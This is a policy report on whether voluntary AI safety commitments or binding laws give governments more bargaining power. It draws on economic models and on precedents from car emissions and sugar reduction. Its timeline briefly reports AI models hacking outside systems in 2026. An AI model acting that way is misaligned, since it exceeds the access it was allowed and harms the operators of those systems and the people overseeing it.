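# Voluntary AI commitments and binding rules: government bargaining power and the record of company promises

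## Voluntary commitments, binding rules and the two negotiations they affect

Governments that want to limit the risks of artificial intelligence can pass binding laws or rely on AI companies' promises. In autumn 2026 the United States government relied on promises. On 14 September President Donald Trump wrote that the only "guardrail" AI needed was a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rebuff in three days to calls for AI safety regulation. On 29 September Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump called the pact "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described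 it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, with the industry regulating itself.

Trump was also negotiating with China in those weeks. In September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He had ruled out binding limits, yet he was asking companies for restraint at home and discussing shared risks with a rival abroad. Did ruling out those limits weaken or strengthen his position in either negotiation? And how far can anyone rely on what the companies signed?

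### The main terms

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make, whether it makes the promise alone, with other companies or to a government. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records a July 2023 promise by seven companies that their AI systems would undergo security testing before release, partly by independent experts. A *binding rule* is a duty set by statute or regulation that a public body can enforce. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties from a developer that breaks it.

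A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was on its release in March 2023. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often set thresholds for training computation instead. The threshold in SB 53 is 10^26 operations. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early example.

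*Adherence* means doing what a commitment says, not just publishing or signing it. A company that signed the 2023 promise on testing adhered to it only if the model was tested before release. Even full adherence may show little, because a company can keep some promises without conceding anything. Prem Trivedi, policy director of the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, told FedScoop that the 2023 promises were broad and not "game-changing", and many of them covered work that the firms would probably have done anyway.

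### Two negotiations

One negotiation is between a government and the companies it could regulate. Officials may want testing, incident reports or early access to unreleased models, while the companies want freedom to build and sell. The two sides can bargain over specific terms, such as how long before release the government gets access to a model. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The change does not prove that companies negotiated the shorter period.

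The other negotiation is between governments, which may want restraint from each other, or at least warning when something goes wrong. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that at the November meeting Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

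In the study of bargaining, a party's *outside option* is what it gets if the negotiation fails, and its *leverage* is its ability to obtain concessions because the other side would do worse without a deal. Suppose a landlord asks a tenant for $1,500 a month to renew a lease, and she can rent an equally good flat across the road for $1,300. She has no reason to pay more than $1,300, and the landlord will probably lower the rent if his flat would otherwise be empty. If another applicant is ready to pay $1,500, he will not lower it, because he can get the full rent without her. The tenant's leverage therefore depends on the landlord's outside option as well as her own.

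An AI company that refuses a voluntary deal has to live with whatever rules follow. If a strict law is likely, a promise that heads it off may be very valuable to the company. If the president has announced that he wants no such law, the company has less to lose by refusing. By this reasoning, which economists have put into a simple model based on the probability of legislation, a government that rules out a law gives up leverage. But legislation is only one source of pressure. Trump also said that the federal government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, Scripps News reported in *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. If the companies believe he would use that power, he has given up less leverage than his words on new laws suggest.

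A president who refuses to impose binding rules on AI companies might weaken his position with them but strengthen it with China. Companies free of legal limits may move faster, and a country that is ahead has less need of an agreement and more to offer in exchange for one. But the refusal might also weaken him with China, because a government can trade only what it can deliver. If Washington has no legal means of holding back its own developers, Beijing has little reason to value an American offer to do so. Evidence from one set of talks therefore will not settle what happened in the other.

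### From a promise to a statute

Several instruments lie between a bare promise and a detailed statute, and they differ mainly in who writes their content and who can punish a breach.

The weakest kind of commitment is a unilateral promise, which a company writes, publishes and can rewrite. Staff, customers and journalists may protest if the company breaks it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so a false claim about safety carries some legal risk. The offence would be the deception, though, and a company does not deceive anyone if it openly withdraws a promise before acting against it.

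A promise made to a government is somewhat stronger. Officials help shape the text, and they can summon the signatories and ask about their progress. The 2023 commitments and the 2026 Accord are of this kind. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the Accord imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. The executive order of June 2026 is about as strong, despite its legal form, because it only encourages developers to share their models.

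An *enforceable self-commitment* is a company's own safety framework that the law requires it to publish and follow. SB 53 imposes this requirement on the largest frontier developers, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the company writes the text that the state enforces, its lawyers have a reason to promise as little as they can. That incentive is weaker for a unilateral promise, since generous wording carries little legal risk when nobody can enforce it.

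The strongest kind of rule is a statute in which legislators set the limits on what companies may do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI, including some forms of "social scoring" (rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it). The heaviest fines under the Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

An instrument can also move along this scale. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Accord also acknowledges that its own steps might one day become law. The Mondaq commentary outlines one possible form of such a law. Congress would require internal controls, independent assessments and a board committee to receive the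 results. Regulators would set minimum standards for the auditors, and the companies and their evaluators would work out much of the technical detail. The statute would specify more than SB 53 does, but legislators would not choose the safeguards.

### The case for voluntary standards

The most practical argument for voluntary commitments is speed. In July 2023 the Biden administration presented the promises as steps that the companies would take immediately, while officials drafted an executive order and prepared to seek legislation. Legislation takes much longer. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate, and the president can veto what Congress passes. Even after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, many AI proposals might not become law before the 2028 election cycle, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Several generations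 of frontier models could be released in that time. But companies that sign quickly can still be slow to act. The signatories of the Accord agreed on their first dates on 3 December, more than two months after the ceremony. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives those dates as 31 December and 31 January.

Supporters of voluntary standards also point to uncertain science. Researchers do not yet agree on which tests reliably reveal a dangerous capability, so a statute that names a particular test or threshold may lock in a poor measure. For example, if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, those models will fall below the computation threshold and outside the law, though they are just as dangerous. A company can revise its own policy in weeks, and it knows things about its models that regulators do not. If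 a government tried to prescribe every safeguard, its rules could soon become obsolete.

These are serious points, but they count more against detailed rules than against binding ones. A legal duty to have effective controls, and to let independent parties test them, lets companies choose their methods. The Mondaq commentary suggests that such a duty may age considerably better than a regulation on how to build a model. The argument from expertise also applies to voluntary commitments. If outsiders know too little to write the rules, they may also know too little to tell whether a company has kept its promises, which would leave the company's management to judge its own controls.

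Trump argued instead that new restrictions could put the American position against China at risk. Taken strictly, this is an argument against any restraint, because a promise to delay a model, if kept, slows a company as much as a law requiring the same delay. It favours voluntary commitments over laws only if the commitments require less or if companies may drop them once a rival comes close.

### The case for binding rules

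The argument for law also begins with competition. A company that spends two more months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. Each company might be willing to wait if all the others did, but not alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, but one executive's view does not remove that pressure. A statute can put the same duty on every developer it covers, including those that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. Voluntary commitments vary in which companies sign them. Amazon and Microsoft were among the seven companies that made commitments in July 2023 but are not among the six that signed the Accord. xAI signed the Accord but was not among the seven, nor among the eight that joined them in September 2023, when the White House announced *Voluntary Commitments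 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Laws do not guarantee equal terms either. Each American state can write its own, and foreign developers may be out of reach. A White House policy framework (2026) proposed federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. This could equalize terms by making requirements stricter or looser, depending on what the federal law contained.

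The more familiar argument for binding rules is that they can be enforced. When the 2023 commitments came out, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomed them as a first step. He told VentureBeat in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that Congress and the White House needed to draft legislation promptly because nobody could enforce the commitments. But penalties influence a company only if it expects to face them, and that takes a public body with enough staff and technical skill to find a breach. A statute without such a body may achieve less than a promise that journalists and employees watch closely.

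The last argument is that statutes last longer than promises. A promise to a government depends largely on the officials who asked for it, and they eventually leave office. Trivedi expected the Trump White House to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and about how they had thought through risks. A statute stays in force until legislators change it, but so do its mistakes, which is why the uncertain science matters so much. Political pressure can also increase. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported that Democrats had won both houses five weeks after the Accord's signing. The Accord's text had not changed, but the companies now faced a Congress more willing to legislate.

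### Dates of the main cases

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | United States | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 12 September 2023 | United States | Eight more companies join them |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
| 17 July 2024 | Britain | The government says it will seek to legislate on the most powerful models |
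| 1 August 2024 | European Union | The AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2025 | California | The governor signs SB 53 |
| By July 2026 | United States | The White House proposes federal preemption of state AI laws |
| June 2026 | United States | An executive order encourages early government access to advanced models |
| Summer 2026 | United States | Safety failures at AI companies include models hacking outside systems |
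| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on an AI safety channel |
| 29 September 2026 | United States | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 3 November 2026 | United States | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi meet for the third time that year |
| 3 December 2026 | United States | Officials and signatories set the Accord's first dates |

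## How the threat of a law sets the terms of a voluntary deal

Economists worked out much of the theory of voluntary deals by studying pollution. From the early 1990s, governments signed hundreds of agreements in which companies promised to cut emissions or waste, often because the companies expected a tax or regulation otherwise. The reasoning carries over to AI fairly easily, because in both cases a company can take precautions that cost it money and mainly benefit other people, and a government may want more of them than the company would choose. Environmental economists call these precautions *abatement*. This section uses *protection* for both pollution control and AI safety measures.

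### One company, one regulator and a possible law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the model that many later papers extend. A regulator and a company bargain over how much protection the company will provide. If they agree, the company provides it and no law follows. If they don't, the legislature adopts a binding rule with a probability p that neither side can change, and otherwise does nothing.

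Each side compares an offer with its outside option. For the company, that is a gamble: with probability p it must pay to comply with the law, and with probability 1 − p it pays nothing. Its expected cost is p times the cost of the law, so it accepts a deal only if

cost of the voluntary protection ≤ p × cost of complying with the law.

The regulator faces the same gamble, so it will refuse any deal it values less than a chance p of getting the law.

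An example with numbers invented for this report shows how each side's terms depend on p, the probability that a law passes. Providing an amount of protection a costs the company a² if it acts voluntarily and 1.2a² if a law requires it, because the law leaves less freedom to choose cheap methods. The law would require a = 10, at a cost of 120. Without a deal, the company therefore expects to pay 120p, so it will accept any a up to √(120p). The regulator in this example values only protection. Without a deal, it expects to get 10p, so it demands at least that much.

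| Chance of a law (p) | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company accepts | Cost of the deal to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10.39 | 81 to 108 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.75 | 25 to 60 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.46 | 1 to 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the deal falls between the two limits depends on who bargains better. But a skilled negotiator can get at most 3.46 when p is 0.1, which is less than the 5 or more that even a poor one will almost certainly get when p is 0.5.

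A deal is possible whenever p is above zero, partly because voluntary protection is cheaper and partly because costs rise faster than protection does. Providing 5 for certain costs the company 25, while an even chance of having to provide 10 costs it 60 on average. The working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a mutually beneficial deal always exists when there is a single company, and that a more probable law generally leads to more protection. If p is high enough, the deal can reach the level of protection that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed. In the example, the company would volunteer the full 10 once p passed about 0.83.

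A government that rules out legislation may not reduce p to zero, because the deal depends on the company's own estimate of p over the years in which it would have to live with a law, and those years can include another Congress and another president. The difference between a small p and zero is large, at least with these numbers. The most the company will accept drops by 2.64 when p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and by 3.46 when p falls from 0.1 to 0. So a government may get something useful from the possibility of a law that it does not expect to pass, provided that it does not say the law is impossible.

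### Forestalling

So far p has been fixed, but companies try to lower it. One way is to regulate themselves before anyone makes them. This is called *forestalling* when it makes a binding rule less likely or weaker.

Suppose the company in the example announces early safety measures that persuade enough legislators to cut p from 0.5 to 0.1. Any deal would have cost the company at least 25 before the announcement, but can cost it at most 12 afterwards. The company therefore gains overall if the early measures cost less than 13, however badly it then bargains.

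That calculation ignores the protection that the early measures provide. Suppose they provide a = 2, cost the company 4 and stay in place whatever happens. If talks now fail, the company faces a 10% chance of paying 120 for the law and a 90% chance of paying only the 4, an average of 15.6. It will accept total protection of up to 3.95, and the regulator will accept as little as 2.8. The regulator has gained 2 units of protection early but lost the chance of a deal worth at least 5.

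Whether forestalling harms the public depends on what would have happened without it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled consumers who must pay to organise before they can win a law. Companies can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost. In their model, this can leave everyone better off, because consumers get some protection without paying for a campaign and companies avoid a stricter law. The three economists set out conditions under which any self-regulation that occurs makes nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. They also found evidence that the threat matters. Companies released fewer toxic chemicals as the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, increased.

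*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) adds a regulator that must put effort into getting a law passed, and reaches a less encouraging result. In the model, the company first decides how much to do on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate a deal. If that fails, it goes to the legislature, where it can raise p by spending time and money gathering evidence and persuading members. The more the company has already done, the less a law would add, and the less effort the regulator will put into getting one. Early action therefore weakens the threat behind the negotiation. The company acts early only if doing so lowers the total it ends up providing, so when early action precedes a negotiated deal, the public gets less protection.

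The result reverses if the regulator cannot negotiate and can only legislate. Early action then helps the public, because some protection remains even if the bill fails. Fleckinger and Glachant concluded that a regulator with little bargaining power would do better if it could not make voluntary deals, while a strong one gains from them. Their result also depends on how the regulator can influence the legislature. If it can change only the strictness of the law and not its chance of passing, early action neither helps nor harms the public.

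Some experimental evidence suggests that modest promises reduce the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to make a joint promise, even if the wording has to be weak to get every company to sign.

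It would be natural to conclude that companies always do more on their own as a law becomes more likely. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that this need not be so. In their model an environmental group decides whether to pay for a campaign, and the industry can head it off by acting first. A law would require protection of 0.5, and protection of z costs the industry z². If a campaign costs the group 0.05, their formulas give the following:

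- When a bill has a 15% chance of passing, the industry can put the group off with protection of only 0.17, and it does.
- When the chance is 50%, putting the group off would take 0.4, at a cost of 0.16. Waiting for the law costs the industry only 0.125 on average, so it does nothing.
- When the chance is 90%, waiting has become expensive, and the industry provides 0.44.

This applies to what companies do on their own to prevent a campaign. The basic result about negotiated deals still holds, and a higher p raises both what the regulator demands and what the company accepts. But a burst of company promises is poor evidence of a strong threat, because a weak threat can produce promises too.

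### Deals with several companies

The AI commitments of 2023 and 2026 had several signatories, and a group is harder to bargain with than a single company. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, derived a "toughest firm principle", by which the company with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, noted that Manzini and Mariotti's 2003 version of this model assumes the parties will reach a deal and explains how they share the gains once they have a reason to agree.

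In the invented example, suppose two companies must sign identical terms. One puts the chance of a law at 0.5 and would accept at most 7.75. The other has better lobbyists, puts the chance at 0.1 and would accept at most 3.46. If the regulator needs both signatures, it gets 3.46 at most. A company bargains harder when it doubts that the law will pass, or when the law would cost it little more than the deal. Higher costs alone don't have this effect. If both companies saw the same chance of a law, and one's costs were double the other's under both the deal and the law, they would accept the same terms.

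A regulator could leave the tough company out, but that company may then *free-ride*, benefiting from promises that others keep. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax if the firms do not cut them that far on their own. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and keep $64.

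If both firms join a voluntary scheme, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it must cut all 4 units and earns $84, while the other makes no cuts and earns $100. A firm would rather stay out if it expects its rival to join, since $100 is more than $96, but would rather join if it expects its rival to stay out, since $84 is more than the $64 it would earn if neither joined. So exactly one firm joins. The scheme meets its target, but at a higher total cost than necessary, because one firm makes all the cuts. In Dawson and Segerson's model with many firms, some also join while the rest free-ride, and the industry still meets the target.

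The result becomes more fragile as the target gets stricter. If the regulator wants emissions of 12, a lone participant would earn only $36, the same as under the tax. It would no longer have a reason to join alone, and one possible outcome is that nobody joins.

Free-riding is a worse problem among AI developers than in the pollution model. In that model it wastes money, but one factory can make up for another's emissions by cutting its own further, because the regulator cares about the total. An AI company that tests its models twice as thoroughly does not make up for a dangerous model that another company released without testing, so free-riding could leave the most serious risk unaddressed.

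### Deals without much of a threat

Governments also sign voluntary deals when no law is in prospect. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes how American climate programmes began. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. Business groups organised against it, won exemptions, and left the White House facing defeat in the Senate. The administration withdrew the tax and later that year presented a plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes.

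Companies joined these programmes for what the government offered. Johnson & Johnson, for example, got free software, technical advice and case studies of other companies' savings. Lyon and Maxwell interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and none mentioned the threat of regulation as important to the programmes. The officials said the agency typically used voluntary agreements where it had no statutory power to act.

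Lyon and Maxwell built this history into their model. The regulator may first propose a tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry. The regulator offers a voluntary programme only if the tax fails, and then it pays companies to join. In the invented example, this adds a payment to the company's side of the calculation. With p at zero and a payment worth 4, the company will provide protection of 2.

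A government that has ruled out a law can still get promises from companies, but it has to offer something in return. This could be money, favourable publicity, technical help or public contracts. The value of the offer then limits how much protection the government can get, unless the company was going to do the work anyway.

### Why a company would keep its promise

The basic model assumes that a company does what it agrees to do. Yet almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding, as Glachant pointed out, so the regulator's only punishment for a breach is to go back and seek the law. That takes time, and a company may care less about a cost next year than about the same cost today. In Glachant's model, the company keeps its promise only if

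cost of keeping it ≤ δ × (cost of the later law + cost of lobbying over it),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how heavily future costs weigh with the company. A company with a low δ may sign with no intention of complying, simply to postpone the law.

The same thing can happen in the invented example if there is no lobbying, δ is 0.8 and p stays at 0.5. The company would sign a promise to provide 7.5, because this costs 56 and the threat of immediate legislation costs 60. But once it has signed, breaking the promise has an expected cost of only 0.8 × 60 = 48, so it will keep promises up to about 6.9 and break larger ones. If an election or a change of policy then cuts p to 0.1, it will keep promises only up to about 3.1, whatever it signed.

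The threat of a law has to last after a voluntary deal is signed. A strong threat at signing may produce demanding terms, but the company decides later whether to keep them, when the threat may be weaker or stronger.

If companies can easily dilute a law by lobbying, a voluntary deal looks better by comparison, but the law is also a poor punishment for breaking the deal. Glachant found that whether deals do better than legislation depends on how responsive the legislature is to lobbying and how much the company discounts the future.

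Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied promises with a penalty attached, and they modelled AI companies directly. In their model two developers race for a large prize. In each round a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but if it wins it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Whether skipping precautions is worthwhile depends on the probability of that disaster. If s is 1.5, there are three cases:

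- Above a probability of about 0.78, developers choose safety without any pressure.
- Between about 0.33 and 0.78, both would do better if both were safe, but competition leads them to skip precautions.
- Below about 0.33, they do better on average by taking the risk.

Only the middle case calls for intervention. But the probability may be unknown early on, when rules would be easiest to introduce. Punishing every developer that skips precautions can stop risk-taking that is beneficial in the model.

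In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers each choose whether to promise safety. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and the other developer or an outside institution then slows down any developer that breaks it. Developers that never promised face no penalty. The researchers simulated a population in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When the risk was low, most developers declined to promise and took risks openly. In much of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy was to promise, act safely if the other developer promised too, and punish cheats. Refusing to promise gained a developer little, because its rival then skipped precautions as well. When punishment was inefficient, some developers promised safety and then cheated.

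The model is a better argument for enforceable contracts than for the voluntary commitments AI companies have made to governments, because developers in the model choose whether to join but face a penalty if they break their promise. The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so in a disaster the winner loses its prize and nobody else is harmed. If disasters also harmed the public, society would want precautions at lower probabilities of disaster, and letting developers opt out would be harmless in fewer cases.

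### Where AI may not fit the model

The bargaining model assumes that both sides know what protection costs. With AI, the largest cost may be losing ground to a rival during a delay, and even the company can only guess at that. The regulator knows even less, so the company has a reason to exaggerate the cost. The company may also be reluctant to show how much it can do. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) argued in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that self-regulation may head off a law but is risky, because if the law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from the companies that have already done the most.

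The regulator must also be able to check the protection it is bargaining for. It can measure emissions from a chimney but may be unable to judge an AI company's internal tests. When it can't, a company under pressure will tend to offer visible measures, such as a published policy or a new committee, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Under a stronger threat, companies may therefore produce more documents without adding much safety.

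Most of these models assume that the regulator wants what is best for society. An administration that cares more about how fast its companies build AI than about limiting the risks might accept a deal that requires almost nothing of them, even when p is high. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warned that voluntary agreements could reduce social welfare. In a later version of Hansen's model, as Glachant described it, a politically biased regulator negotiates with a polluter while the legislature wants what is best for society. The regulator and the polluter can then both gain from a deal that keeps the legislature from acting. A president who opposes AI regulation and faces a Congress more willing to regulate is in a similar position, though legislators have biases too.

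The last assumption is that companies want to avoid a law. Some may want one because it would bind their rivals or reward what they have already done. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* cites Alcoa, an aluminium company that had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level. Alcoa decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation, and the president of its energy division stressed that any such law should take past progress into account.

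A law that would hold back a company's competitors can leave no room for a deal. Suppose the law in the invented example would still cost the company 120 but would also bring it this benefit. If p is 0.5 and the benefit is 60, the company will accept protection of up to 5.48 instead of 7.75. If the benefit is more than 70, the company will reject even the regulator's minimum of 5 because it would rather wait for the law. Threatening such a company with legislation gains the government nothing, and promising never to legislate would take away a benefit the company wanted.

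### Predictions

These models conflict in places, but together they suggest five patterns to look for in the record of AI commitments. The chance of a law is hard to measure, so the most useful cases are those where it clearly rose or fell.

1. When a law is a real prospect, negotiated commitments will require companies to do costly things that they were not already doing. If companies make costly concessions when they see no prospect of a law and get nothing in return, the model is missing something important.
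2. When a law is unlikely, governments will mostly get promises to continue existing practice, or will have to offer benefits in exchange for more.
3. Companies will make some of their promises while legislators are considering a bill, and they or their allies will then cite those promises as a reason to weaken or delay it.
4. Adherence will depend on the threat at the time when a company has to act. If the threat recedes after signing, companies will first neglect the promises that are expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check.
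5. Joint commitments will be about as demanding as the most reluctant necessary signatory will accept. Where a government does not need every signature, some companies will stay out, and some of those that joined will ask for a law to bind the rest.

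## Results of voluntary agreements in older industries

Other industries have made promises like those of AI companies, and officials and researchers have had years to measure the results. The threat behind these promises varied. European carmakers negotiated while the European Commission openly threatened to legislate. British drinks makers faced a tax with a fixed starting date, but makers of biscuits and chocolate did not. American chemical companies feared new regulation after a disaster, and American nuclear operators already had a regulator that could shut down their plants.

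### Carbon dioxide from European cars

In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Member governments wanted 120 grams by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, and the European Parliament wanted binding limits. Instead, in July 1998 the trade association ACEA voluntarily committed its 11 carmaking members, including Volkswagen, Renault and Fiat, to an average of 140 grams by 2008, a cut of about a quarter.

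The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had told Parliament a month earlier that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed, according to its *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998). It kept the threat in place after the deal, stating in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the causes lay outside the companies' control. ACEA openly used its commitment to forestall regulation, writing in the text that it assumed the commitment would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or carbon dioxide.

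Under the monitoring plan, governments would supply registration data and the Commission would report every year. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, complained in its briefing *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the official figures regularly came out late. The target applied to the association's average, so no company had its own quota, and one that lagged could hope others would make up for it.

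ACEA's average fell from 170.4 grams in 2000 to 163.7 in 2003, according to Commission figures on EU Monitor. The agreement had set an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, so the carmakers passed the only check on their average before the deadline. They then needed to cut 4.7 grams a year to reach 140 grams by 2008, but for the next three years they cut about one gram a year. Their average in 2008 was 153.3 grams, more than 13 grams above the target.

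By then the Commission had proposed a law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams for new cars, and this time each manufacturer had its own target. The rules covered 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. A manufacturer over its limit had to pay a premium for every car it registered, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. Until 2018 the premium was €5 for the first gram over the limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram, so a manufacturer 10 grams over would owe €710 per car.

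Measured emissions then fell much faster. The European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010) puts the 2008 average for all new cars, including Japanese and Korean makes, at 153.5 grams. Provisional data in the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016) put the 2015 average at 119.6. That is a fall of nearly 5 grams a year, compared with about 2 a year for ACEA's members between 2000 and 2008. Only Aston Martin and Ferrari faced fines for 2015, according to Gardner Business Media's *Most European Carmakers Met 2015 CO2 Targets*.

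The law did not cause all of this fall. The largest relative drop came in 2009, three years before any penalty applied, when Europe was in recession and several governments were paying drivers to scrap old cars. The measurements are also disputed. Niang reported in *EEA announces fall in emissions from new cars in 2015* that, according to Transport & Environment, manufacturers had achieved much of the fall by manipulating outdated laboratory tests, and efficiency on the road had barely changed for four years. If so, companies responded to the penalties partly by improving their test results without making cars more efficient on the road.

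Even so, the voluntary agreement missed its target by a wide margin on the same kind of test. It may also have delayed binding limits. Parliament called for them in 1997, but no carmaker could be charged for exceeding one until 2012. The agreement gave member governments a reason not to try to pass a law in 1998, though nobody can know whether they would have passed one without it.

### Sugar in British food and drink

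Britain tried a voluntary programme and a tax at almost the same time. In 2016 the government asked the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals and chocolate. That March it also announced a levy on soft drinks with added sugar, which took effect in April 2018. Manufacturers initially paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and 24p a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more.

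Public health officials monitored both drinks makers and food companies using household purchase data, and published figures for individual companies. But the two groups faced very different threats. Drinks makers knew the tax rate, the starting date and how far they had to cut sugar to avoid paying. Food companies knew only that the government might consider other measures if they made too little progress.

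The table gives changes in the average sugar content of products sold in shops, from the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022).

| Products | Policy | Target | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks with added sugar | Levy | None | −46% (2015 to 2020) |
| Foods in the programme | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −3.5% (2015 to 2020) |
| Packaged milk-based drinks | Voluntary, exempt from the levy | −20% by 2021 | −29.7% (2017 to 2020) |
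| Packaged blended juices | Voluntary, outside the levy | −5% by 2021 | −2.8% (2017 to 2020) |

Sugar content fell by far more than the average in breakfast cereals (14.9%) and yogurts (13.5%), but by only 0.9% in chocolate. People bought more of the foods in the programme, partly because the pandemic kept them at home, so the total sugar sold in them rose by 7.1%. The total sugar sold in soft drinks under the levy fell by 34.3%, even though people bought more of those too.

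Soft drink companies made many of their recipe changes before anyone had paid the levy. According to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), the levy raised £240 million in its first year rather than the forecast £520 million, because companies had already changed their recipes. The share of products with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml fell from 51.7% before the announcement to 17.9% in February 2019. The law worked very quickly when it was certain to take effect and companies could avoid paying by cutting sugar, as the government wanted.

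The gap between 46% and 3.5% does not measure the effect of the levy, because sugar is harder to replace in some products than in others. A drinks maker can use sweetener and water instead, but in chocolate or biscuits sugar also provides bulk and texture, so removing it can spoil the product.

Soft drinks that were not under the levy are a better comparison than food. Dutch producers agreed with their government to cut calories, and the average sugar content of their drinks fell by 38.2% between 2012 and 2024, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Soft drink sector cuts sugar content by 38.2%*. In Australia, the industry pledged a 25% cut in sugar and achieved 21%, according to the Australian Beverages Council's *Sugar Reduction Pledge Delivers 21% Drop in Sugar Content of Non-Alcoholic Beverages*. British producers under the levy cut sugar by more than either, in five years. The levy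 probably made a difference, but a much smaller one than the comparison with food suggests.

The makers of the milk-based drinks in the table beat a voluntary target, but they had also seen the government tax similar products, and officials had said they would review the exemption for milk-based drinks. In November 2025 the government decided to end the exemption from January 2028. It also lowered the levy's threshold for all drinks to 4.5 grams.

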